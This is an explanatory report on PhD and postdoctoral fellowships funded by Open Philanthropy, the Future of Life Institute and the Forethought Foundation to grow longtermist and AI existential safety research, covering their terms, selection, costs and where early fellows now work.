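# PhD and early-career fellowships as a route into longtermist academic research

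## What were these fellowships meant to do?

A research fellowship pays a person to study or do research, usually for a fixed number of years. Universities and governments award thousands of them in established subjects. From 2018, three organisations used fellowships to build up subjects that barely existed in universities. They paid PhD students and recent graduates to work on the long-term future of humanity, or on the danger that artificial intelligence (AI) could cut that future short. Their programmes were the Open Phil AI Fellowship, the Global Priorities Fellowship and the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety.

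### The ideas behind them

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. The usual argument is that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, that their lives matter as much as ours, and that some of what we do today could affect them. Strong longtermism goes further, holding that the long-term future is the most important feature of our most important choices. Writers in the field have not always distinguished the two. *Updates from the Global Priorities Institute and how to get involved*, from late 2018, used "longtermism" for the view that long-run effects are the "primary determinant of the moral value of our actions today", which is close to the strong version. The institute's researchers were also looking for the best objections to that view.

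Global priorities research is academic work, mostly in philosophy and economics, on how to use resources to do the most good. A philosopher in this field might ask how bad human extinction would be, or whether it makes sense to pursue a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. An economist might ask how fast an economy should grow if new technologies raise consumption but also risk catastrophe.

The Future of Life Institute uses the term "AI existential safety" for research on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and how to reduce that risk. An existential catastrophe permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, and extinction is the clearest example. Researchers don't have to be longtermists to work on this, because those who expect dangerous AI within a few decades can do it for the sake of people already alive.

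### The three funders

Open Philanthropy was a grantmaker that mainly directed the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It began funding work on AI risk in 2015 and chose classes of AI fellows from 2018 to 2022.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that funds and campaigns on risks from powerful technology. *FLI October 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) announced its fellowships for PhD students and for postdocs, which are named after the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin. His gift, along with money from the Shiba Inu cryptocurrency community, paid for FLI's $25 million grants programme. FLI later added a fellowship for PhD students of US-China AI governance, and in 2026 it paused applications to all three.

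The philosopher William MacAskill founded the Forethought Foundation in 2018 within the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The foundation advertised its Global Priorities Fellowship that November and planned to start paying fellows in September 2019. It worked closely with the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at the University of Oxford, and in 2023 the two merged the fellowship with GPI's summer programme for early-career researchers. The foundation shut down in 2024, according to EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*. GPI closed in July 2025. Forethought Research, which MacAskill also co-founded, is a separate organisation.

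These funders were financially linked. Open Philanthropy gave the Forethought Foundation £278,488, and it had already put $1,186,000 into a grants competition that FLI ran in 2015.

### Why pay people during a PhD?

A PhD student works under a supervisor, a professor who advises on the research and whose letters of reference matter for years afterwards. The student writes a thesis over roughly three to six years. In machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, a thesis is often several conference papers combined; in philosophy it may be a book-length argument or a few long papers. Those who stay in academia then usually take one or more postdocs, which are fixed-term research jobs. Some eventually get a faculty post and supervise students of their own.

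Money affects the choice of topic much more in some subjects than in others. A machine learning professor typically pays students out of a grant, so they work on something the grant covers. Dewey (2017), who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that it had until then supported students mainly through their professors. A fellowship that pays the student directly gives them more freedom to choose a topic. Philosophy students mostly pick their own thesis topics anyway, so a funder there has more to gain from making a topic look interesting and respectable than from money alone.

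The case for action started with researchers' incentives. In 2016 Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the fields of AI and machine learning gave researchers little incentive to engage with the risks. He put fellowships under "pipeline building", which meant producing more people who know the technical research deeply and also know the risks. Dewey added that a new field needs professors who can host students, students who want to work on the problems, and workshops where they can meet, and that each is hard to get without the others. PhD students were a good place to start because they already had many of the skills and could still explore a wide range of problems.

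Dewey's further reason was that the field's growth could at least be measured. Nobody can rerun history to see which grants helped, so Open Philanthropy wanted to track growth instead. That is sensible, but a field can add people without making anyone safer, and Dewey allowed that growth might turn out to be the wrong strategy.

For global priorities research, the argument came from the history of ideas. Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris (2017), in *Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world*, pointed to neoliberalism, which was a fringe movement in economics in the 1940s and 1950s but was dominant in public policy by the 1980s. They attributed this partly to its leaders' heavy investment in training academics. Hutchinson was then helping to set up GPI. The example shows that the route can work, though it took about forty years. But it is one success picked out after the fact, and we can't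 tell from it how many movements trained academics and got nowhere.

### From a stipend to new supervisors

Put together, the funders' statements imply a chain of six steps.

One purpose of the money was to free students' time. A funded student no longer depends on a supervisor's grant or on extra teaching, and can try an unusual question. This fails if the student already had that freedom, because the fellowship then only replaces other funding. The Open Phil AI Fellowship ran this risk, since Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, told students who already had funding that they could apply if the mission and community appealed to them. FLI covered existing PhD students only if they would not otherwise have funding for AI existential safety research. The Forethought Foundation's basic stipend was too small to live on, though its fellows could apply separately for full funding.

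The fellowships were meant to form a cohort whose members would meet, argue and come to see one another as colleagues, which matters if nobody else in their department cares about the subject. Open Philanthropy planned gatherings once or twice a year, and the Forethought Foundation planned a yearly workshop. But the seven people in the first Open Philanthropy class were spread over six universities in three countries. A student who sees the other fellows for a few days a year and a supervisor's research group every week will probably absorb more from the research group.

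**The student picks a risk-relevant question.** A fellowship might not cause this, either because the student relabels work they would have done anyway or because they would have chosen such a question without the money. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) raises both concerns in its review of the 37 projects from the 2015 competition. Staff had become more concerned about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" while the researchers continued their existing work. Eight other grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who, staff thought, would quite likely have pursued similar projects without the funding. The review covered project grants, mostly to established researchers, so it is a warning about fellowships and not evidence against them.

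**The student publishes.** A PhD student will struggle to get an academic job without papers, which other academics review. The Global Priorities Institute gave priority to projects that "the normal run of academic research" was unlikely to produce. That is a good rule for a funder who wants to add something new, but it is risky for the student, because few reviewers may know the topic and few journals may want it. A cautious student will drift back towards questions that the discipline already rewards.

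**The graduate gets a post.** For a postdoc, this usually means finding a senior academic who wants to host the work. FLI made this a formal condition. Harvard FAS's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety* tells applicants to find a mentor, typically a professor, who commits in writing to support their safety research. Beyond the postdoc, philosophy tends to lose people because it has far more PhDs than permanent posts, while machine learning tends to lose them to companies that pay several times what a university can.

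**The new academic supervises others.** This step could turn a few dozen fellowships into a field, but it is slow. Someone who began a five-year PhD in 2018 and then did a two-year postdoc could take on students from about 2025, and the earliest of those students would finish around 2030. Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI (AI with an impact at least comparable to the Industrial Revolution) at more than 10% by 2036. Dewey acknowledged the tension, but argued that building the academic field was among the best ways to prepare experts even for short timelines, because it meant finding PhD students who already had many of the necessary skills and getting them to work on the problems as soon as possible. If he is right, much of the value comes at the third and fourth steps, and the fellows do not all need to become professors.

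Long chains lose many people even when each step works fairly well. If each of the six steps had an independent 80% chance of success, about 26% of fellows (0.8⁶) would reach the end. The 80% figure is made up, and the calculation is too harsh in one respect, since a fellow who leaves for a safety job outside academia may do as much good there. Whether that counts as a success depends on what the funder wanted.

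### Three different aims

Open Philanthropy asked the least of its fellows. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018), which announced the first class, gave them "a broad mandate to think through which kinds of research" would be most valuable, and then to act in whatever way they thought most likely to improve outcomes from AI. The staff also wanted a community with a culture of trust and debate. They selected for an interest in making AI's long-term impacts a central focus of research, but the fellows worked on topics as varied as poker-playing programs, computational models of how people learn language, and robots that learn safely.

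The breadth was deliberate, since Open Philanthropy also had a narrower option. In the same year it gave separate scholarships to two other AI researchers, as part of an effort to grow technical AI safety through "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers". Looking back on the funder's early years in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen defended the flexibility it gave to grantees, many of whom disagreed about what the risks were and how to reduce them. But a broad mandate makes failure hard to recognise, because a fellow who thinks carefully about AI risk and decides to carry on as before has arguably done what the funder asked.

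The Future of Life Institute designed its fellowships around a specific problem, existential risk from AI. Its *Technical PhD Fellowships* includes analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, as well as technical work that could reduce the risk to extremely low levels. Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model, counts to the extent that it helps predict whether the model's future behaviour could be catastrophic. Work on helping self-driving cars avoid collisions, or on making AI systems generally more competent, does not count unless the researcher has a coherent plan for applying it to existential risk.

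FLI also wanted a research community free of financial conflicts of interest. By the 2025 round, it asked each fellow to agree to give half of their gross pay to charity if they joined certain AI companies within two years of finishing, even on a safety team. The condition applied to companies that race to build artificial general intelligence without pushing for strong binding regulation. FLI named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples.

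The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) said in 2018 that it wanted to "found global priorities research as an academic field", so that governments and international bodies could eventually draw on it. The fellowship extended that effort to students at other universities. The Forethought Foundation's advert from the same month, *Global Priorities Fellowship*, already called the subject an academic discipline, though GPI was still trying to establish it as one, and invited applicants with no experience of it. By 2022 GPI was particularly interested in visitors who might move into related academic research in the longer term, at GPI or elsewhere. A university job was therefore much closer to the purpose of the global priorities programme than to that of Open Philanthropy's.

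### Counting outcomes on two scales

Because the fellowships had such different aims, classifying fellows only as "stayed" or "left" would be misleading. Each fellow needs two codes, one for where they work and one for what their work is meant to achieve.

The place can be an academic post (a faculty, postdoctoral or research position at a university), an AI company, another company, or a non-profit or government body. People who have not finished their degrees count as still studying, and those with no traceable current position as not found. The purpose has three values:

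| Purpose of the work | Test | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-relevant | Its stated main purpose is to understand or reduce catastrophic risk, align AI (make it reliably do what people intend), or improve the long-term future | Testing whether AI models deceive the people who oversee them |
| Adjacent | It could help with those aims, but nobody presents it as being for them | Making image classifiers more robust; the economics of growth |
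| Neither | It has no clear link to those aims | Making image generators run faster |

The test relies on stated purpose because an outsider can check it on a web page or in a paper. It will give too much credit to people who relabel old work and too little to people who write robustness papers with safety in mind but don't say so.

A hypothetical fellow, Ines, finishes a PhD on how AI systems can learn what people want. She turns down a postdoc and joins a team at an AI company that tests new models for deception. Her codes are "AI company" and "risk-relevant", because she has left academia but still works in the field. If she instead became an assistant professor and worked on making image generators faster, her codes would be "academic post" and "neither", because she would have left the field. A count of professors would include her only on the second path, as a success. Open Philanthropy's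 mandate plainly allowed for the first. FLI would consider her move to the company a net negative for humanity if it were one of the companies FLI named.

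## What did each fellowship offer, and how were students chosen?

The Open Phil AI Fellowship and the Future of Life Institute's PhD fellowships could each fund a whole doctorate. The Global Priorities Fellowship gave a student £5,000 a year, about a sixth of the stipend the other two paid, and normally did not cover tuition. The funders changed their terms over the years, so the table gives the latest terms unless it names a date.

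| | Open Phil AI Fellowship | FLI PhD fellowships | FLI postdoctoral fellowship | Global Priorities Fellowship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stipend | $40,000 a year | $40,000 a year in the US, UK and Canada | $80,000 a year in the US, UK and Canada | £5,000 a year; from 2023, £5,000 once |
| Tuition | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | No, but early fellows could apply for full PhD funding |
| Research fund | $10,000 a year | $10,000 | $10,000 | None separate from the stipend |
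| Length | Up to five years, renewable | Five years, extendable | Three years, renewed annually | At first up to the end of the degree; in 2022 one year, renewable once; from 2023 a four-week programme |
| Subjects | AI and machine learning | AI existential safety, or US-China AI governance | AI existential safety | Mainly philosophy and economics |
| Career stage | Current and incoming PhD students | Incoming PhD students, and current ones without other funding for this work | Postdocs with a mentor | Master's and PhD students, later also postdocs |
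| Events | Gatherings once or twice a year | Online and in-person meetings | Online and in-person meetings | Yearly workshop; from 2023 four weeks in Oxford and a reunion |
| Obligations | No set topic | Research within FLI's definition; for technical fellows, a pledge about jobs at AI companies | Research within FLI's definition; the same pledge | From 2023, writing and presenting a research proposal |

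### Open Philanthropy's five classes

An Open Phil AI fellow's package included $10,000 for travel, equipment and other research costs. In 2019 Open Philanthropy funded fellows through the fifth year of their PhD, so someone who joined at the start of their second year could expect four years of support. By the autumn of 2021 it was offering up to five years, with the possibility of renewal.

Applicants submitted letters of recommendation along with their own materials. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) lists that year's criteria as academic excellence, technical knowledge, and interest in making good outcomes from transformative AI more likely. When it announced the winners, Open Philanthropy also mentioned careful reasoning. None of this required a safety project or previous work on safety, so an applicant with outstanding papers and a sincere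 but recent interest in AI's long-term impacts fitted the criteria well.

The class sizes and awards below follow Open Philanthropy's own grant records, counting the people it named. The rates and averages are simple divisions.

| Class | Fellows named | Applicants | Acceptance rate | Award | Award per fellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | Under 3.9% | $1.245m | $178,000 |
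| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | Under 4.6% | $2.325m | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | Under 2.7% | $2.3m | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | 1.3% | $1.0m | $200,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | Not given | Unknown | $1.84m | $167,000 |
| Total | 41 | | | $8.71m | $212,000 |

Across the first four classes, Open Philanthropy chose 30 people from more than 1,130 applications (under 2.7%), though some people may have applied twice. Applications more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, and the 2021 class was half the size of the 2020 class. An applicant's odds therefore fell from roughly one in 22 to one in 79 within two years.

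With so few applicants chosen, the fellows were going to be people who were already doing very well. Open Philanthropy noted at the time that, in the first class, Noam Brown had already created Libratus, the first AI to beat top humans at no-limit poker, and Chris Maddison was a founding member of the AlphaGo project and a research scientist at DeepMind. Two members of the 2019 class, Lydia Liu and Max Simchowitz, had won a best paper award the year before at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. If these people later became professors or ran research teams, that is weak evidence about the fellowship's effect, because they were likely to do so anyway. This is a selection effect, meaning that fellows already differed from other students before the award.

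The fellows also mostly came from a few universities. Twelve of the 41 were at the University of California, Berkeley, eleven were at Stanford, and MIT and Oxford had four each. That may just reflect where strong machine learning students go, but it means that most fellows already had famous supervisors and well-known research groups, and so had less to gain from an outside funder's name on their CV.

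Thirty-five of the 41 had also started their PhDs when Open Philanthropy announced their class, and the other six were incoming students. Most of the 35 had biographies that describe a research programme in progress. Adam Gleave, in the 2022 class, was in his fifth year. A fellowship can still change the direction of a student in that position, but the student has less of the PhD left and more work already under way.

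### What the grant records disagree about

The award figures are estimates because Open Philanthropy committed to paying several years of tuition at universities in different countries, and it didn't know future fees or exchange rates when it announced each class. Two of the five totals also differ between its records and those of Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz make many of their grants.

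Open Philanthropy announced its 2021 class as four researchers receiving about $1,000,000, but the announcement includes five biographies (Collin Burns, Jared Quincy Davis, Jesse Mu, Meena Jagadeesan and Tan Zhi-Xuan). Good Ventures lists five researchers and about $1,300,000. That is about $250,000 each for four people or $260,000 each for five, so Open Philanthropy may have added a fifth fellow after writing the announcement and never corrected the total. This is a guess, but it is more plausible than the fifth person receiving nothing. The acceptance rate would be 1.3% with five fellows or 1.0% with four.

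For 2018, the table and the Good Ventures copy of Open Philanthropy's grant record list the same number of fellows, but the Good Ventures amount is $1,135,000, which is $110,000 less than the table's. A revised tuition estimate could easily explain the difference. Using the Good Ventures figures for both years raises the programme's total from about $8.7 million to $8.9 million and the average from $212,000 to $217,000, so the choice of figures makes no important difference.

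The 2022 figure needs a different correction because five of that year's eleven fellows also held FLI's new Buterin fellowship, and Open Philanthropy and FLI split the cost of those five equally. The five were Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein, Usman Anwar and Zhijing Jin. (Open Philanthropy mistakenly called them postdoctoral fellows. All five were current or incoming PhD students, and FLI has them on its PhD list.) If the $1.84 million is Open Philanthropy's share alone, it paid for the equivalent of 8.5 full fellowships at about $216,000 each, which looks close to the average. One of the eleven, Cassidy Laidlaw, deferred the fellowship to 2023.

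The cost per fellow varied a lot between years. Five full years of stipend and research money comes to $250,000 before tuition, and only the 2019 class exceeded that per fellow. Seven of its eight members were at American universities, where fees are high and doctorates are long. In the 2018 class, three of the seven members were in Europe, and several were well into their degrees. These sums are commitments, so a fellow who left the PhD early would presumably have drawn less.

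### The Future of Life Institute's fellowships

FLI launched its fellowships in September 2021 with a package very similar to Open Philanthropy's. CoinDesk (2021) reported that the PhD award provided up to $40,000 a year for five years, plus $10,000 for expenses such as travel and computing. FLI pays for the fellowships out of the Buterin and Shiba Inu money and runs them with the Beneficial AI Foundation, another non-profit.

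The published terms are unclear on two small points. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes a flat stipend of $40,000, while Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* says the fellowship covers the stipend set by the student's programme, up to $40,000. A student whose department pays $35,000 would receive $5,000 more under FLI's wording. FLI also doesn't make clear whether the $10,000 is a yearly sum, though *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021), from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, put it at $10,000 a year. If so, the full award is worth $250,000 plus tuition, the same as Open Philanthropy's.

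The bigger difference was that FLI at first wanted people who would start their PhDs in 2022, not existing students, according to the same notice. Within a couple of weeks it had opened the award to existing students without other funding for this work. But it kept its offer to reimburse shortlisted applicants for the fees on up to five PhD applications, which only helps people who have not started. It also invited the first shortlist to an information session about research groups where they could do this kind of work. This was a sensible use of a small amount of money, because a student's topic probably depends more on their supervisor than on who funds their stipend, and FLI could reach some applicants before they had chosen a supervisor. Open Philanthropy's 41 fellows included six incoming students, three of whom it shared with FLI.

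FLI's other main selection criterion was the topic. It funds research that fits its definition of AI existential safety, which would have excluded many of the projects Open Philanthropy's fellows were working on when they won their awards. FLI's announcements don't include applicant numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether its process was more or less competitive than Open Philanthropy's.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists 17 PhD fellows, with eight in 2022, two in each of the next three years and three in 2026. The split between years is not completely firm. In August 2026 FLI listed Yawen Duan at Cambridge as one of three fellows in the class of 2023, but by October it had moved Duan to Oxford and the class of 2026. Open Philanthropy paid half the cost of five of the 2022 fellows, so FLI's own money covered the equivalent of five and a half fellows that year.

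The postdoctoral fellowship went to even fewer people. Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* lists one fellow for 2022, one for 2023 and two for 2024. The award lasts three years with annual renewal, according to Research Connect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships*. If the research fund is yearly, a postdoc costs FLI $270,000 over three years, about as much as a doctorate before tuition.

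The third programme from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*, offers the same stipend, tuition and research fund as the technical award, but its students study how the United States and China could reduce the risks of competing over AI. FLI suggests questions such as what would stop the two countries from cutting corners on safety in a race, and which treaties, standards or institutions would suit them. It named three fellows in 2025 and two in 2026. The programme's published terms do not include the pledge about jobs at AI companies that the technical fellows make.

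That brings FLI's total to 26 people. Open Philanthropy had 41 fellows, five of whom were also FLI fellows, so there were 62 people across both.

### The Global Priorities Fellowship

The Forethought Foundation first advertised this fellowship on a philosophy jobs board in November 2018, offering £5,000 (then about $6,500) a year to full-time master's and PhD students anywhere in the world. Students applied for one year and could then extend the award until the end of their degree through what the foundation called a simple process. The foundation encouraged fellows to spend the money on things like conference fees and computer equipment. It also offered sessions with a productivity coach and paid the costs of the yearly workshop, where fellows could get advice from more senior researchers.

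The foundation told fellows they would have "a good chance" of getting full PhD funding, which was open only to them. Its lists of fellows don't show who received it, so in the first classes one person may have had £5,000 a year while another had an entire doctorate paid for. By 2022 the published terms no longer offered full funding, and the stipend ran for one year with a possible second.

The advert mentioned five vacancies, but the foundation took many more people. Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* names 14 members of the 2019 class who came back for 2020, so the first class had at least 14. Ten were in economics or a closely related field and four were in philosophy. The 2022 class had 37 members. By their own descriptions, about 19 worked in economics and 15 in philosophy (counting the history and philosophy of science), with one each in law, politics and psychology.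 All but three were current or incoming PhD students.

The Forethought Foundation chose fellows with a broad range of research interests. Some of the interests in its 2022 list are clearly global priorities research, such as the psychology of existential risk, or how to decide when there is a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Others are far from it, including market design, reinforcement learning for investment portfolios, and the ethics of managing earthquake and tsunami risk. This range fits the original advert, which welcomed newcomers. It also means that being on the list is weaker evidence of a fellow's commitment to the subject than being on FLI's list.

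GPI had its own summer visit, the Early Career Conference Programme. It brought PhD students, postdocs and early-career faculty to Oxford for four weeks in June and paid for their travel and accommodation. Each of them had a supervisor from GPI's research staff, worked on one project and presented it at a conference at the end. In 2022 the two organisations used a joint application, and GPI gave everyone on the summer programme a Global Priorities Fellowship unless they opted out. So some of the 37 fellows of 2022 may have spent a month in Oxford and others only a few days.

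The 2023 merger removed that ambiguity by making the month in Oxford the core of the fellowship. The first combined programme ran from 12 June to 7 July, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship*. Each fellow developed a research proposal with a supervisor, presented it at a closing workshop, and could return the following June for a reunion. Those who had finished their projects could present them at GPI's own workshop and compete for a prize. The Forethought Foundation still paid the £5,000, though usually not to postdocs.

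Applicants to the merged programme sent a CV, a reference, a short statement of why they were applying, and up to a page on two or three ideas they might explore. The Global Priorities Institute told them it expected the ideas to be very rough, but asked them to explain why the topics mattered. It also said that previous experience or interest in the field was desirable. The application tested whether someone could come up with a relevant question, which Open Philanthropy's criteria did not directly do. Neither organisation published the number of applicants, so the Global Priorities Fellowship's acceptance rate can't be compared with Open Philanthropy's.

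### Similar awards at Oxford

GPI also funded some doctorates through scholarships that are easy to confuse with the fellowship. The Parfit Scholarship covered fees and at least £19,000 a year in living costs for three years of an Oxford DPhil (the university's name for a PhD) in philosophy. If a scholar already had funding for the first three years, GPI's money started when that ran out, so that they could afford a fourth. The economics equivalent was the Atkinson Scholarship. GPI paid for the first two years, and Oxford's economics department paid for the rest.

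GPI awarded the scholarships from 2019 to 2023, with at most two a year across both subjects, so there were no more than ten new scholars. It chose them partly for how much it expected them to contribute to global priorities research over their careers. In that respect, the scholarships resembled FLI's PhD fellowship more than the Global Priorities Fellowship did. The published terms do not rule out holding a scholarship and the Global Priorities Fellowship together, so the £5,000 may have been the smaller award for an Oxford student on the Forethought Foundation's list.

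*The winner of the Derek Parfit Memorial Prize has been announced*, from the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), describes an award of £5,000 a year for up to nine terms, for Oxford philosophy students who would spend a term on a project at GPI. The prize is separate from the Global Priorities Fellowship, which offered the same sum.

The predoctoral programme employed economics graduates at GPI as research assistants for a year or two before they applied for PhDs. The University of Oxford's *Pre-Doctoral Research Fellow in Economics* offered a salary of £29,614 to £35,326 for one such post. Because these graduates had not yet chosen a PhD programme or supervisor, they could choose both with global priorities research in mind. The programme's alumni need to be counted separately from the fellowship's, because GPI employed them full-time, while the fellowship mostly supported people already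 doing doctorates elsewhere.

### A doctorate or a summer

At the 2018 exchange rate, the average Open Phil AI fellowship cost about as much as 33 of the Forethought Foundation's £5,000 stipends. A year of stipends for Forethought's 2022 class, excluding its one postdoc, came to £180,000 (about $234,000), slightly more than Open Philanthropy committed to one typical fellow. This comparison slightly understates the cost of Forethought's programme because it leaves out travel, accommodation and the time Oxford researchers spent on supervision.

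A full award can free a student from depending on a professor's grant for years and, in principle, determine whether they do the PhD at all, which a £5,000 stipend can't do. If the Global Priorities Fellowship changed anyone's career, it was probably through the people they met in Oxford or a project they started there and continued afterwards. Its plausible effects are a new paper, a thesis chapter on a different subject, or a later job application to somewhere like GPI. The full award can have these effects too, but Open Philanthropy's gatherings were much shorter than a month and covered a field in which the fellows already had plenty of colleagues.

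It would therefore be unfair to expect the same share of each group to end up in risk-relevant work. If we generously assume that every full fellowship put one extra person into the field, the £5,000 stipend would match it per dollar by raising each fellow's chance of entering the field by three percentage points. In a class of 37, that is about one extra person, which a count of where the fellows went couldn't distinguish from luck. A large effect from the full awards would be easier to see in a count, but Open Philanthropy selected so strictly that its fellows would have looked impressive even if the awards had no effect.

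## Where did the Open Phil AI Fellows go?

Most of the fellows with known current jobs work at universities, and most of them don't describe their work as being about catastrophic risk. The count below covers only 12 of the 41 fellows Open Philanthropy named: the whole 2018 class, four of the eight from 2019 and one of the ten from 2020.

In the table, "not found" means that a search found no page from 2025 or 2026 with the person's current post. "Not traced" means that nobody looked the person up for this count, so such pages may exist for those 29 fellows.

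| Class | Fellows | Academic post | AI company | Non-profit | Not found | Not traced | Risk-relevant | Adjacent | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2019 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
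| Total | 41 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 29 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Of the 11 people with a known post, three (27%) do risk-relevant work, or six (55%) if adjacent work counts as risk-relevant. Including adjacent work makes the most difference for the 2018 class, which goes from none out of six to two out of six.

These percentages can't be applied to the whole programme. Depending on what the other 30 fellows are doing, between 3 and 33 of the 41 (7% to 80%) could be in risk-relevant work. The share in academia is probably too high, because universities keep staff pages up to date while people at companies often stop maintaining theirs. For example, Bosch's *Felix Berkenkamp* listed him in April 2024 as a research scientist working on how learning systems can explore safely. He may well still be there, but the page is too old to confirm it, so he counts as "not found".

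There is also no comparison group. More than 170 people applied in 2018 and didn't get the fellowship, and nobody has published where they ended up. If many of the strongest rejected applicants also became professors, four academic posts out of seven would be unremarkable.

### How firm the codes are

| Fellow | Class | Latest post | Purpose of the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aditi Raghunathan | 2018 | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon University | Adjacent |
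| Chris Maddison | 2018 | Assistant professor, University of Toronto | Neither |
| Felix Berkenkamp | 2018 | Not found | Not found |
| Jon Gauthier | 2018 | Postdoc, University of California, San Francisco | Neither |
| Michael Janner | 2018 | Researcher, OpenAI | Neither |
| Noam Brown | 2018 | Research scientist, OpenAI | Neither |
| Ruth Fong | 2018 | Lecturer, Princeton University | Adjacent |
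| Andrew Ilyas | 2019 | Professor, Carnegie Mellon University | Risk-relevant |
| Julius Adebayo | 2019 | Co-founder and chief executive, Guide Labs | Risk-relevant |
| Lydia Liu | 2019 | Assistant professor, Princeton University | Adjacent |
| Max Simchowitz | 2019 | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon University | Neither |
| Dami Choi | 2020 | Technical staff, Transluce | Risk-relevant |

None of the three risk-relevant codes is beyond dispute. Ilyas gets his from a profile on FLI's website, Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Ilyas*, where he answers the question of why he cares about AI existential safety. He works on making AI systems more predictable, which he calls fundamental to AI having a long-term positive impact on humanity. That meets the test of stated purpose. But anyone answering FLI's question would naturally connect their research to the long term, and the same research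 on a different website might look like ordinary work on reliability. (The profile is undated. Ilyas was a first-year PhD student in May 2019, so a page that has him as a professor is probably recent.)

Adebayo's company makes AI models that people can inspect and steer. That goal is close to the definition of alignment, but the models are also a commercial product. Choi's code is based only on her employer, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding and overseeing AI models, and her own work there might have little to do with risk. A strict reader could reject all three codes and a generous one could add the three adjacent cases, so the defensible count among these 11 people ranges from zero to six.

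The classification of Raghunathan's work depends heavily on who describes it. According to her biography on the site of a machine learning podcast, TWIML AI's *Aditi Raghunathan*, she aims to find the root causes of frontier models' failures and improve their "reliability and safety". That is general robustness work, so she counts as adjacent. But Open Philanthropy later gave Carnegie Mellon $343,235 over three years for her research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. The grant came from its programme on risks from advanced AI, so the funder evidently thought the work would reduce risk.

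### The university path

Five of the seven academics are professors who run their own research, three of them at Carnegie Mellon. Fong is on Princeton's teaching faculty, and Gauthier is a postdoc.

Raghunathan's career comes closest to what a funder building an academic field would hope for. She won the fellowship in the second year of her PhD at Stanford. She finished in 2021, did a postdoc at Berkeley and then moved to Carnegie Mellon, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan*. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, made her an early-career fellow in 2022. In a 2025 profile for the funder, she explained that models trained on huge amounts of data do impressive things but also learn shortcuts that fail when conditions change. She was already researching reliability in 2018.

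Open Philanthropy has also supported her as a professor since August 2021, so it has backed her both as a student and as someone who could train students. Her career is a better argument for sustained funding than for the fellowship alone, since nobody can separate the effect of her stipend from that of the later grants.

Maddison has gone further and already trained PhD students. When Open Philanthropy announced its 2020 class, it named him as one of the two supervisors of Choi, a fellow in that class, only two years after his own award. He could supervise so soon because he was well into his doctorate in 2018.

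As of November 2026, Maddison's own page lists six former PhD students and three former postdocs, none of whom is at a university. Two of the PhD students, Choi and Daniel Johnson, went into safety-related work at Transluce. The other four went to companies: Huawei, the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, Magic AI and Thinking Machines. This is one small research group, so it is weak evidence about machine learning in general.

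His list also shows how little one can learn from a job title. Five of the nine are a "member of technical staff": the two at Transluce, which studies AI models, and one each at Magic AI, Thinking Machines and Microsoft AI, which build them.

Maddison's title has a similar problem. The University of Toronto listed him as on leave in March 2026, and its undated page *Chris J. Maddison — Biography* also lists him as a research scientist at DeepMind. He may have spent the leave at a company or on something else. He studies how the structure of real-world data affects which capabilities AI systems develop, and he wants to build AI for medicine and biology. His work could be called adjacent, since a better understanding of how capabilities emerge might help people anticipate dangerous ones. But he presents it as a way to make AI useful where data is scarce, so he counts as neither.

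Liu joined Princeton in 2024 after a postdoc at Cornell. Princeton University's *Lydia Liu* describes her subject as the theory of machine learning and algorithmic decision-making, with a focus on their effects on society and welfare. Hers is the weakest of the three adjacent cases because the harms usually studied in this area, such as a lending algorithm that leaves some borrowers worse off, are much smaller than a catastrophe. Methods for predicting how a system will change the world around it could still carry over.

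Simchowitz started at Carnegie Mellon in January 2025. His page lists the theory of learning for robotics first, and says his interest in how systems cope with conditions unlike their training grew out of it. He would count as adjacent if the order were reversed. With only 11 people, one such judgement moves the total by nine percentage points.

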